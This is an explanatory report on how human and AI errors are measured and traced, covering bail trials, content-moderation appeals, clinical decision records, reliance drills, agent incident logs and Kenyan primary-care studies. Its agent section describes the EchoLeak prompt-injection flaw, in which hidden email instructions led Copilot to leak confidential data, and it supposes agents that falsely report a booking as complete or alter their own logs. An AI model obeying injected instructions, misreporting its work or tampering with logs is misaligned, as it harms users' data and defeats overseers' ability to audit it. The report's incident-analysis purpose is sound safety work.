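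A second example is a screening tool that helps social workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. The tool predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years. Social workers have reported overriding it partly because they care more about whether the child is safe now. A social worker who is right to worry about a child's safety this week may therefore look wrong two years later. If managers respond by pressing staff to follow the tool, they could make decisions worse even as the measured error rate falls.

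A decision can also change the outcome later used to judge it. Suppose social workers investigate 100 families, 40 of which would have seriously harmed a child without help, and their help prevents 30 of these cases. The records will show 10 cases of harm and 90 apparent false alarms, although only 60 of the investigations were unnecessary. More effective help would make the social workers' judgement appear worse, because each case they prevent looks like a false alarm in the records.

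Analysts can test a proxy in several ways. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues recommend a thought experiment called the oracle test, in which analysts ask what would still worry them about a model that predicted the proxy perfectly. A perfect predictor of foster-care placement, for example, would reproduce the county's placement decisions, including the bad ones. Analysts can also compare decisions with several outcomes. If social workers' overrides look wrong when judged by foster-care placement but right when judged by later hospital visits, the proxy may well be at fault. A third option is to calculate how inaccurate a proxy would have to be to reverse the conclusion. If analysts know how often the proxy is wrong, they may be able to correct for it. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) developed a method for this in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, which also allows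 for the effects of the decision itself. But finding out how often a proxy is wrong usually requires a better measure for at least some cases, and the organisation may not have one.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

In some cases, the decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome, which is known as the selective labels problem. Lenders cannot observe whether the rejected applicants mentioned earlier would have repaid their loans, and courts cannot observe whether the people they detained would have re-offended if released. Even a perfect outcome measure does not help in these cases.

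Suppose a bank approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of them default. The bank knows it made 30 wrong approvals. It could also have made anywhere from 0 to 400 wrong rejections, so its overall error rate could be between 3% and 43%.

The 600 cases with known outcomes are not typical, so scoring people and models only on those cases can mislead. Loan officers may have approved applicants with short credit histories only if they had a secure job, and the model's data may not include job security. Most of these borrowers repay, so short credit histories look safe in the records. A model that approved everyone with a short credit history would score well on these records but do badly in practice. According to Guerdan, Holstein and Wu, earlier studies found that, after adjusting for selective labels, human decisions predict outcomes better than a naive comparison suggests.

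A bank can estimate how many of its rejections are wrong by approving a random sample of the people it would normally reject. If it lends to 40 of the 400 and 30 repay, it can estimate that about 300 of the rejections were wrong, though the other 10 borrowers default. Courts can't easily do the same with defendants they consider dangerous.

Courts can sometimes estimate errors by comparing judges. An early version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) mentions studies that use the nearly random assignment of cases to stricter and more lenient judges. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants, of whom 7 are arrested again, and a lenient one releases 80, of whom 12 are arrested again. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would have released, plus 20 more, then 5 of those 20 are arrested again, and the strict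 judge would have detained the other 15 unnecessarily. This reasoning fails if the two judges disagree about who is dangerous as well as about how much risk to accept.

### Randomising who sees the recommendation

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), the published version of that paper, sets out a method that works even if researchers don't know everything the judge knows. It randomises whether the judge sees the AI's recommendation and doesn't require anyone to release a defendant at random.

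In the paper's application, a judge decides whether to release an arrestee on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to impose cash bail. A false negative is a signature bond followed by a new crime. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would not have committed a new crime if released on a signature bond. The method has four steps.

1. A computer produces a recommendation for every case, whether or not the judge will see it.
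2. Chance determines whether the judge sees the recommendation.
3. The judge decides every case, and researchers record what people released on signature bonds go on to do.
4. Researchers compare the results of the two groups.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases in each group.

| | Judge alone | Judge with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 560 | 600 |
| Signature bond, new crime (false negative) | 140 | 120 |
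| Cash bail | 300 | 280 |

Researchers can see directly that the AI prevented 20 false negatives. They can't see the false positives, because nobody knows how the people given cash bail would have behaved on signature bonds. But because the groups were formed at random, both should contain about the same number of people who would commit no crime on a signature bond. Each of these people either gets a signature bond and is counted in the first row, or is a false positive. The first row is 40 higher with AI, so there must be 40 fewer false positives. In total, the AI prevented 60 errors per 1,000 cases.

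The judge working alone may have made anywhere from 40 to 300 false positives, so the judge's overall error rate is between 18% and 44%. Ignoring chance differences between the groups, the error rate with AI is exactly 6 points lower, wherever in that range the judge's own rate falls.

The method rests on four assumptions:

- Assignment is random. The method can also use non-random data, but only if researchers can account for every relevant difference between the groups.
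- Every case has some chance of ending up in either group.
- The recommendation affects the arrestee's behaviour only through the judge's decision. This would fail if the judge told arrestees about their risk scores and this changed how they behaved.
- Seeing a recommendation in one case doesn't affect the judge's decisions in others.

The last assumption seems the most doubtful, since people learn from advice. A judge who has seen many recommendations may start to anticipate them when they are hidden, which would shrink the measured effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues limited their analysis to first arrests to make this less likely.

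The method does not require researchers to know why the judge decided as they did. This is a major advantage because judges often have information that is missing from datasets. In slides for a talk on *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Imai (2025) cites a police officer's affidavit and a defence lawyer's account of the arrestee's family and job as examples.

The same reasoning would work in the mole clinic, where biopsies show only whether the moles that doctors remove are cancerous. If the clinic randomly chooses which patients' doctors see the model's output, the groups with and without AI should contain about the same number of cancers. If biopsies find 88 cancers in the group with AI and 80 in the group without, the AI has prevented about 8 missed cancers, even though nobody knows how many cancers doctors missed in either group.

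### The Dane County bail experiment

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and nine facts about criminal history to score arrestees on their risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation of a signature bond or cash bail. The data cover 1,891 first arrests. The judge imposed cash bail on 238 people without the PSA and 243 with it, and gave signature bonds to 705 people in each group.

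Showing the judge the PSA changed some decisions. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 70% of cases when it was hidden and 76% when it was visible. The changes didn't make the judge noticeably more accurate, as there was no statistically significant difference in false negatives, false positives or total errors.

The trial had no group in which decisions followed the PSA alone, but the researchers could still partly compare the PSA with the judge. The 2024 version gives these counts for cases where the judge did not see the recommendation.

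| | PSA recommends signature bond | PSA recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge gives signature bond | 510 | 195 |
| Judge imposes cash bail | 89 | 149 |

When the judge and the PSA agree, they are right or wrong together, so these cases don't affect the comparison. In the 195 cases where only the PSA favoured cash bail, researchers can see how the person behaved on a signature bond and therefore who was right. That leaves the 89 cases in the bottom left, where who was right is unknown. If, for illustration, 146 of the 195 people committed no new crime, the PSA would have been wrong about them and the judge about the other 49, a difference of 97. The unknown cases could shift this difference by at most 89 in either direction, so the PSA would have made between 8 and 186 more errors than the judge. The actual analysis narrows the range further by combining both groups.

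It found that the PSA alone would have produced significantly more false positives than the judge, with no clear difference in false negatives. This fits the raw data, in which the PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of all cases and the judge imposed it in about 25%.

Whether the judge was better overall depends on how bad each error is. With new crime as the outcome, the judge was clearly better if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a crime. At lower ratios, including equal weights, the results were inconclusive. The PSA alone was not clearly better at any ratio tested, from 0.01 to 100. The paper's summary that algorithms did worse than the judge is therefore well supported for false positives, but less so for total errors.

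The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open-weight language model, and asked it to choose between a signature bond and cash bail. It too produced many more false positives than the judge. Llama 3 is far behind current models, so this result is weak evidence of how current models would perform. But because the method needs only a recommendation for each case, researchers could test a newer model on the same data without running another trial.

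The findings cover one county and the first 12 of the trial's 30 months, and the researchers present them as an illustration of the method, not as the trial's final results. Randomisation also does not solve the proxy problem, because the trial still uses recorded arrests to measure crime. The definition of a correct decision depends only on what a person would do if released on a signature bond. If someone would commit a crime either on a signature bond or after paying cash bail, the method counts cash bail as correct even though it does not prevent the crime.

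### What appeals can prove

People who appeal against decisions are not a random sample, so the share of appeals that succeed is a poor estimate of the overall error rate. Agarwal and colleagues show that appeals can still establish a minimum number of errors. They consider a platform that removes posts automatically and reverses some removals on appeal.

Let *F* be the number of wrongful removals, which nobody knows, and *R* the number of removals that the platform reversed. If every reversal corrected a real error, there were at least *R* wrongful removals, so *F* ≥ *R*. But some reversals may not reflect real errors, for example because the platform restored a post as a goodwill gesture. If ε is the share of such reversals, then (1 − ε)*R* reversals did correct real errors, and so

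*F* ≥ (1 − ε)*R*

In the paper's illustration, a platform declares in advance that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong. It then removes 1,000,000 posts and reverses 47,000 of the removals. The limit allows 30,000 wrongful removals. If ε is the share of reversals that did not correct real errors, the platform has missed its target when (1 − ε) × 47,000 is more than 30,000, which is true when ε is below 1 − 30,000/47,000, or about 36.2%. To claim that it met the target, the platform would have to argue that at least that share of its reversals did not correct real errors.

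Who appeals and why doesn't matter, because wrongful removals that nobody contests can only add to *F*. If all the reversals are genuine, the platform has missed its target once it reaches 30,000 reversals, about 64% of the eventual total, so there is no need to wait for every appeal.

However, each reversal must belong to one of the 1,000,000 removals and count only once. A platform that compares this year's reversals with this year's removals may break this rule, because some of the reversals will concern last year's removals. The second review must also use the same evidence and standard as the original decision. This could be a serious limitation outside content moderation. If a welfare office reverses a refusal because the applicant sent in a missing payslip, the refusal may have been correct on the evidence available at the time.

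User reports can similarly establish a minimum number of missed violations. If the platform removes another 140,000 posts only after users report them, and it had wrongly left all of these up, its recall is at most 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or 88%, even if every original removal was correct. This limit holds only if the 1,000,000 includes every removal of such content, whichever team or system made it.

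A platform may have few successful appeals because it makes few mistakes, because its users do not know that they can appeal, or because its reviewers reject appeals they should grant. If only 2% of removals are eligible for appeal, at most 2% can be reversed on appeal, so reversals cannot reveal a breach of a 3% limit. A platform could also make its record look better by granting fewer appeals. Counting reversals offers the least protection to groups who rarely appeal, because it misses errors that nobody appeals.

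Agarwal and colleagues all work at Meta, which runs some of the largest moderation systems, and they report no empirical results. It is unclear how often reversals would exceed a platform's limit, or whether platforms would declare limits strict enough to be exceeded, since EU law requires them to publish accuracy figures but not to set targets in advance. The paper cites European Commission figures showing that users contested about 165 million moderation decisions over two years and that platforms reversed about 30% of them. These totals combine many platforms and kinds of decision, so they can't show whether any one platform missed a target. If a platform's reversals stay below its limit, finding out whether it met the target requires auditing a random sample that includes removals nobody appealed.

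## How can a record show whether the person or the model went wrong?

An audit can estimate how many decisions were wrong, but preventing more errors requires knowing where each decision went wrong. Much of the evidence exists only at the time of the decision, so someone has to decide in advance what to keep. A year after examining a mole, a dermatologist can't reliably recall what she thought of it before she saw the model's output, and the manufacturer may have replaced the model.

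### The minimum record

Suppose a dermatologist finds a mole suspicious. The model then rates it harmless, she accepts the advice, and nobody takes a biopsy. Eleven months later, another doctor diagnoses a melanoma in the same place. The table shows a full record of this case and the question each entry helps answer.

| Field | Entry | Question nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| The case as it stood | Photograph, patient's age and history | Was there anything to see at the time? |
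| Her judgement before the advice | Suspicious, take a biopsy | Did the advice change her mind? |
| AI output and confidence | Harmless, 93% | Was the advice wrong, and how sure was it? |
| Software version | 4.2 | Which other patients' moles did the same model assess? |
| Acceptance or override, with reason | Accepted, "model confident, photo blurred" | Why did she follow the advice? |
| Final decision | No biopsy | What did the clinic do? |
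| Later outcome | Melanoma after 11 months | Was the decision wrong? |
| Number of decisions | 8,000 moles assessed with version 4.2 | Is this failure rare or common? |

If the clinic kept only the final decision, its file would read "no biopsy". Once the melanoma was found, managers would probably conclude that the dermatologist had missed it and send her for more training. The full record shows that she had recognised it and then changed her mind because of wrong advice, so training her to recognise melanomas would not fix the problem.

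The record also shows that the model may not be the main problem. A 93% chance that a mole is harmless leaves a 7% chance of cancer. If one missed cancer is as bad as *k* needless biopsies, a biopsy is worthwhile when *k* is above about 13 (0.93/0.07). Suppose the clinic follows up 400 moles that version 4.2 rated about 93% likely to be harmless, including those that nobody biopsied. If about 28 are cancers, the model's confidence was accurate, and the clinic was probably wrong to treat 93% as an all-clear. If 80 are cancers, the model is overconfident and the manufacturer needs to fix it. The dermatologist's case looks the same either way, so the clinic needs the other decisions to tell which is true.

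Version numbers matter because models change often. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis in which 44.9% of the radiology AI devices authorised in the US had received software updates. A clinic that doesn't log the version will mix the errors of a faulty model with those of its replacement.

The stated reason is probably the least reliable entry, since people may tidy up their reasoning afterwards. It still helps separate mistakes from disagreements about goals, as when social workers override a foster-care prediction because they are worried about a child's safety this week. The clinic should ask for reasons in a random sample of both acceptances and overrides, so that the extra work doesn't discourage overrides.

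### The judgement before the advice

A wrong final decision can arise in four ways, depending on whether the person's first judgement and the AI's advice were right. *Under what influence*, by Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, includes these four in a scheme of eight patterns; the other four end in a right decision.

| First judgement | AI advice | Likely explanation of the wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
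| Right | Wrong | The advice misled her |
| Wrong | Right | She kept her mistake despite good advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | She made the same mistake as the model, which may have reassured her |
| Right | Right | Something went wrong afterwards |

Campagner and colleagues link the last pattern to extreme aversion to algorithms, but a slip in entering the decision seems at least as likely.

Telling these patterns apart and applying the stricter definition of over-reliance both require a record of the person's first judgement. Campagner and colleagues applied their scheme to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Final decisions matched the AI's advice up to 81% of the time, but this included cases where the clinician's first judgement already matched it. In the MRI study, the odds of keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice were about seven times the odds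 of switching to the correct answer.

Collecting first judgements has drawbacks. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that in many workplaces nobody makes an independent judgement before the AI gives its advice. They also warn that people may stick to an answer once they have committed to it, which could partly explain the MRI result. A clinic could compromise by asking for a first judgement in a random tenth of cases. This would be enough to estimate how often the advice misleads people, but most records of individual mistakes would lack a first judgement.

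Many studies do not report how people responded to the AI's advice. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies published between 2019 and 2025. None reported how often clinicians accepted or overrode the advice, and only two specified in advance which safety outcomes they would monitor. In one trial, a tool that predicted children's risk of asthma attacks reduced clinicians' workload but made no clear difference to asthma control. Clinicians may have ignored useful predictions or followed useless ones, and a developer would need to know which before trying to improve the tool.

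Some trials may collect the data without reporting it. Another trial in the review tested an AI that looked for signs of a weak heart in electrocardiograms. Clinicians who took no action after a positive result received weekly email reminders, so the trial must have tracked at least some of their responses.

### Tracing an error to its cause

Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose a five-stage pathway from a weakness in an AI system to harm. The missed melanoma might fit these stages as follows.

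1. Upstream vulnerability: the manufacturer trained the model on few blurred photographs.
2. AI behaviour: the model rates a melanoma as 93% likely to be harmless.
3. Human and workflow response: the dermatologist accepts the rating.
4. Effect on the decision or system: the clinic takes no biopsy and arranges no follow-up.
5. Harm: the melanoma grows for 11 months.

Each stage has a matching control. Organisations check the data before deployment, test the model locally, and test how staff respond to wrong advice. They then monitor the effects on care, such as waiting times, and report incidents in enough detail to learn from them. Real events can skip stages or branch, but using the pathway makes investigators less likely to stop at the first fault they find. In this case, the manufacturer could add blurred photographs to the training data, and the clinic could require a second look whenever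 the dermatologist and the model disagree. Either change might have prevented the harm.

The proposed incident report covers the product and version, intended use, clinical setting, state of the input, output and its uncertainty, user's response, action taken, severity, affected subgroup, corrective action and recurrence, plus an exposure denominator where one can be defined. Severity, corrective action and recurrence are useful additions to the minimum record because they help show whether a fix worked. But the list leaves out the person's judgement before the advice, so a report on the missed melanoma could omit that the dermatologist was initially right. Nobody has yet validated the template in practice.

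Even a complete record shows only what happened and in what order, which may not reveal the cause. In drug safety, doctors sometimes stop a suspect drug and give it again to see whether the reaction returns. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, recommend similar tests for AI, in which investigators reproduce the error and then change or remove parts of the system. The manufacturer could run the saved photograph through version 4.2 again. If the model still classifies the mole as harmless but gets it right once someone sharpens the image, the blur is a likely cause. Balendran and colleagues add that automatic logs often lack the clinical context needed for such tests, so reports should also describe the working environment and the events leading up to the error.

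Investigators can't ask the dermatologist to decide again, because she now knows the answer. They could mix the case into her colleagues' routine work and randomly choose who sees the model's advice. If 18 of the 20 colleagues who don't see the advice choose a biopsy, but only 8 of the 20 who do see it, the advice contributed to the error, and most of her colleagues would have made the same mistake after seeing it.

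### Too much reliance, or reliance in the wrong cases?

An acceptance rate is no better than a count of overrides at showing whether the decisions were good. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of an AI that makes ten recommendations, seven of them right, to a person who accepts seven. All ten final decisions are right if she accepts exactly the right recommendations, but only four are right if she accepts all three wrong ones and rejects three right ones.

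For yes/no decisions, three totals are enough to tell these situations apart. Let *M* be the share of recommendations that are right, *A* the share that the person accepts and *F* the share of final decisions that are right. Their equations imply that

share of all cases in which she accepts right advice = (*M* + *A* + *F* − 1) / 2

The dermatologist in the original example received right advice on 90% of moles, accepted 95% of all advice and made the right decision on 91% of moles. The formula gives 0.88, which matches the 880 moles out of 1,000 on which she accepted right advice. A clinic can therefore work out how often its doctors accepted or rejected right and wrong advice without linking advice to decisions case by case, but it can't tell which cases went wrong.

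The totals also don't show whether she follows the model too often or on the wrong moles. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these two problems. It defines reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. It counts only disagreements because accepting the advice changes nothing when the two already agree. It then compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, knows how often the person and the AI are each right in cases of that kind, and picks one of their two answers.

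Suppose the dermatologist and the model initially disagree about 100 moles.

| | Model right | Dermatologist right | She follows the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photographs (50) | 45 | 5 | 40 |
| Blurred photographs (50) | 15 | 35 | 30 |

An ideal decision-maker would follow the model on every clear photograph and the dermatologist on every blurred one, and get 45 + 35 = 80 right. If the dermatologist can't tell whether she or the model is right within each group, she gets 60 right on average, no better than if she always followed the model.

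She follows the model 70 times, while the ideal decision-maker follows it 50 times. The best way to follow it 70 times is to do so on all 50 clear photographs and 20 blurred ones, which gives 45 + 6 + 21 = 72 right answers. She gets 20 fewer right answers than the ideal, so 8 of these are due to following the model too often (reliance loss) and 12 to following it on the wrong moles (discrimination loss). The paper divides both losses by the most that combining the person and the model could gain over always following the better one. Here that is 80 − 60 = 20, so the losses are 0.4 and 0.6.

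The two problems need different remedies. Telling her how accurate the model is overall might reduce the reliance loss. Warning her that the model does badly on blurred photographs would address the discrimination loss, which is larger here.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and others in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Bansal and others suspected that explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that people relied on it somewhat too much, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the shortfall from ideal performance came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions. The main estimate of ideal performance may be too high because it was fitted to the same data, but a more cautious method supported the same conclusions.

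In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the people that even the ideal decision-maker gained very little from the human judgements, so training people to rely on the AI more selectively would have achieved little.

### Reliance drills

Records of real decisions contain few errors if the model is good, and the right answer may take months to emerge. Planting errors avoids both problems. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes exercises in which an organisation deliberately worsens an AI's output and checks whether staff notice, and compares these exercises to the fake scam emails that companies send to test employees.

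In their medical example, doctors review AI-drafted emails to patients. About one draft in a thousand contains a small but important planted mistake. If a doctor tries to send one of these drafts, the software blocks it and warns the doctor. If many doctors miss these mistakes, the organisation considers wider training or a change in how it uses the AI.

Hunter and colleagues discuss several objections to these drills. A planted error could harm someone if it slips through, so they advise against live drills in settings such as nuclear command, where the risk is always too high. Staff who know they could be tricked at any moment may become anxious, start rejecting good advice, or switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. The proposed safeguards, which include debriefings and letting doctors suspend drills when an email is urgent, seem sensible. There is no evidence yet that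 the benefits of the drills outweigh the drawbacks. The paper outlines a randomised trial with about 150 medical students but reports no results.

Drills are also a poor way to judge individuals. A doctor who reviews 20 drafts a day for 220 days a year would face only about four drills. If she catches 90% of planted errors, she still has a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of missing at least one. But 200 such doctors would together face about 880 drills a year, which is enough to compare two screen designs or to see whether people miss more errors late in a shift.

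Someone who rejects all AI advice would pass every drill, so an organisation should also measure how often staff reject good advice. As with real errors, showing that the AI made a doctor perform worse requires comparing aided work with unaided work.

### Why blame falls on the nearest person

In 2018, a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian. Hunter and colleagues use the crash as an example of over-reliance, noting that police said it would have been "entirely avoidable" if the human driver had paid more attention. They also quote a report that the car's software "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Both accounts can be true, but only better software would protect people near every car that runs it.

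The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology.

This happens because the operator acts last, her name is on the decision, and anyone can imagine her acting differently. The people who chose the model's threshold or decided how many cases she must review did so months earlier, and they don't appear in a record that contains only the final decision.

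Many errors have more to do with the interface or workload than with the person or the model. Sebin and Karaman Sebin give the examples of an interface that encourages people to rely on output inappropriately, and of checks assigned to clinicians who lack the time or authority to do them. They also cite evidence that clinicians accept fewer alerts when the alerts repeat. Naye and colleagues cite studies in which clinicians overrode more than half of medication alerts. A doctor who dismisses a correct alert after 60 useless ones has made an error, but telling her to be more careful is unlikely to prevent the next one.

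To detect such causes, a record needs to include the time spent on the case, the number of cases and alerts in the shift, and what the screen displayed. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the model's errors when they have two minutes per case but only 20% when they have 30 seconds. If so, the clinic probably needs more staff or fewer cases. Busy shifts may also bring harder cases, though, so randomly varying the caseload would give a clearer answer than comparing ordinary shifts. If the same data show that one reviewer approves everything within two seconds while colleagues with the same caseload do not, it is fair to hold that reviewer responsible.

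### AI agents

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, often using tools such as a web browser or a calendar. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to book a biopsy, but the patient never gets an appointment. The agent may have misread the referral or received a wrong answer from the calendar, or a staff member may have given it an ambiguous instruction. The agent's final message, "booking complete", would not show which of these happened.

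Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend keeping three kinds of information:

- Activity logs, which include the agent's instructions, the information it received, its written reasoning and its actions.
- System documentation, which includes the exact version and a log of changes.
- Tool information, which includes what each tool allowed the agent to do and any errors it returned.

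Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed. Hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Public information does not make clear whether the model mistook the instructions for a genuine request or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. The model's written reasoning might help to settle this, but Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always reflect how a model reached its output.

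*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to identify what reports on attacks against agents should contain, including what the agent read from and wrote to its memory and on whose authority it took each action. EU law requires some logging but does not specify such fields.

They also distinguish the autonomy that designers intended from the autonomy the agent had in practice. If staff must approve every step but someone approves 40 in a minute, the agent is working almost alone. A log entry of only "approved by a human" would lead readers to blame that person. The log should also describe what the person approved, because the screen position of a click doesn't show what the button did.

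Pustozerova and colleagues note that components can each work as expected and still cause an incident through their interaction, so people filling in a form that allows only one cause may have to give a wrong answer. They also warn that a compromised agent could alter its logs to hide what happened. It is therefore safer to store the logs where the agent can't change them.

### Detailed logs and privacy

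More detailed logs help investigators but also reveal more about patients and staff. The simplest way to protect their privacy is to delete the logs quickly. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic, for example, stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, kept them longer for violations of its usage policies, and let some business customers arrange for no storage. A 30-day limit would be far too short for the mole clinic, where the melanoma was discovered after 11 months.

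A better compromise, suggested by Ezell and colleagues, is to include redacted logs in incident reports while developers keep the complete logs for investigators who need them. They also suggest keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or more serious. Balendran and colleagues similarly suggest private databases that only designated analysts can use.

Removing names may not be enough to keep patients anonymous when reports circulate more widely. A 19-year-old with melanoma at a small rural clinic may be easy to identify from those facts alone. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend replacing free text with categories broad enough to contain several cases each. But a category such as "skin image, adult, missed diagnosis" would leave out the blurred photographs that explain the error. Shared reports can therefore help show that several clinics have a similar problem, but finding the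 cause will usually require the full records.

Staff have privacy interests too. A log of first judgements includes every wrong first impression, even those the dermatologist corrected before they affected anyone. If managers use the log to appraise her, she has a reason to call every doubtful mole "suspicious" before looking at the advice. The clinic would then lose the entry that showed she was right about the melanoma. It should therefore keep first judgements out of appraisals and show them only to the people who investigate errors.

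## What has been found where human and machine errors were both counted?

Much of the evidence on the errors people and AI make together comes from simulations and written cases. The exceptions are studies of Kenyan clinics, Swedish breast screening and American self-driving cars, which compared errors or their consequences during ordinary work. The results mostly favour AI, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on what counted as an error and how thoroughly people looked for errors.

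### Primary care in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship instead of a medical degree. Its tool, AI Consult, checks the clinician's notes and suggests changes. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is far behind current models.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit of 1,469 patient encounters mentioned earlier. It covered July to September 2024, when clinicians had to click a button to get advice. A panel of Kenyan doctors compared the notes written before the click, the AI's response and the final notes, so they could look for the clinician's errors, the AI's errors, and errors that passed from one to the other.

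| What the reviewers found | Encounters |
|---|---|
| Safety concern in the clinician's first notes | 547 (37%) |
| Actively harmful recommendation by the AI | 115 (7.8%) |
| Harmful recommendation that reached the final notes | 67 (4.6%) |
| Existing risk reduced or removed after the AI's advice | 118 (8.0%) |

According to the paper's abstract, clinicians fully removed the risk in all 118 encounters in the last row, but the detailed results show 67 full removals and 51 partial ones. Of the 67 harmful recommendations that reached the notes, clinicians adopted 25 fully and 42 partly. On either count, the AI's advice helped more often than it harmed.

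The paper also reports that clinicians followed 58% of the harmful recommendations but only 22% of the helpful ones. The 58% is close to the result of the simulation in which physicians missed about two thirds of the planted errors in AI-drafted messages. Part of the gap between harmful and helpful recommendations may come from clinicians keeping to their original decisions, rather than from a preference for bad advice. Clinicians changed nothing in response to the AI in 62% of encounters. When the researchers re-examined the harmful recommendations that reviewers had rated as major, most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already chosen. A clinician who ignores the AI completely will seem to follow bad advice of this kind and to reject any good advice that calls for a change. The stricter definition of over-reliance, which requires a switch from a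 right answer to a wrong one, would exclude such cases.

The review had no comparison group. Clinicians used the tool in 47% of consultations and may have chosen the harder ones, so the error rates may not apply to the rest.

### Did the tool reduce errors?

By January 2025, Penda had rebuilt AI Consult to check every visit automatically. It shows a green, yellow or red signal, and clinicians must acknowledge a red one before they can continue. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 20,589 visits to 57 clinicians who had the tool with 18,990 visits to 49 clinicians who did not. The paper gives a total of 39,849 visits, which is 270 more than the two groups combined. Penda had randomly assigned the clinicians at each of 15 clinics to one group or the other.

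A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. They saw only the notes and did not know that the study concerned AI. They scored each visit's history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The results cover March and April 2025, after a month in which clinicians got used to the tool.

| | Errors without AI | Errors with AI | Relative reduction |
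|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The error rates in the table are approximations calculated from two other figures in the paper. For diagnosis, the tool prevented one error per 18.1 visits, or 5.5 per 100. If that is a 16% reduction, the rate without the tool was 5.5 / 0.16, or about 35%.

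All four reductions were statistically significant, but the physicians often disagreed about what was an error. Two of them rated each of 1,387 visits, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.22 to 0.29. For diagnosis, this means they disagreed in roughly a third of visits about whether there was an error.

As in the earlier audit example, random reviewer errors would make the tool look less useful than it is. Suppose each physician misjudges 21% of visits, independently and equally often in either direction, which would produce about as much disagreement as the study found. Correcting for reviewer error then changes the diagnostic error rates from 35% and 29% to about 23% and 14%, which makes the second rate around 40% lower than the first. I would not put much weight on these numbers, since real reviewers' errors don't follow such a simple pattern, but the calculation shows that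 poor agreement doesn't by itself explain the result.

A bias in favour of the tool is more worrying. AI Consult prompted clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the median length of their notes was about 600 characters, against 490 in the other group. A clinician who asks about allergies but doesn't write down the answer looks careless to someone who sees only the notes. Better record-keeping could therefore account for much of the improvement in history-taking. It is less likely to explain the fall in treatment errors, because clinicians in both groups have to record what they prescribe.

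Korom and colleagues also had AI models rate the visits. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. On history-taking, GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians slightly more often than they agreed with each other. But OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and the model inside AI Consult, and an AI rater may give higher scores to notes that a similar AI has shaped. OpenAI also funded the study and took part in the analysis.

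In the first month, diagnostic errors were 6% lower and treatment errors 4% lower with the tool, but neither difference was statistically significant. Penda could see why, because it also ran the AI silently on the comparison group's visits. Clinicians who saw the red warnings left problems unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same share as clinicians who didn't see them. After Penda coached its staff and told each clinician how they compared with their colleagues, the share fell to 20%. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. The study therefore measured the combined effect of the AI, the coaching and feedback, and the extra time with each patient.

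### Did patients do better?

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested nearly the same tool in a randomised trial between April and July 2025. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers, 52 of whom had the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two physicians judged each reported event without knowing the patient's group.

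Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports this adjusted estimate as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI.

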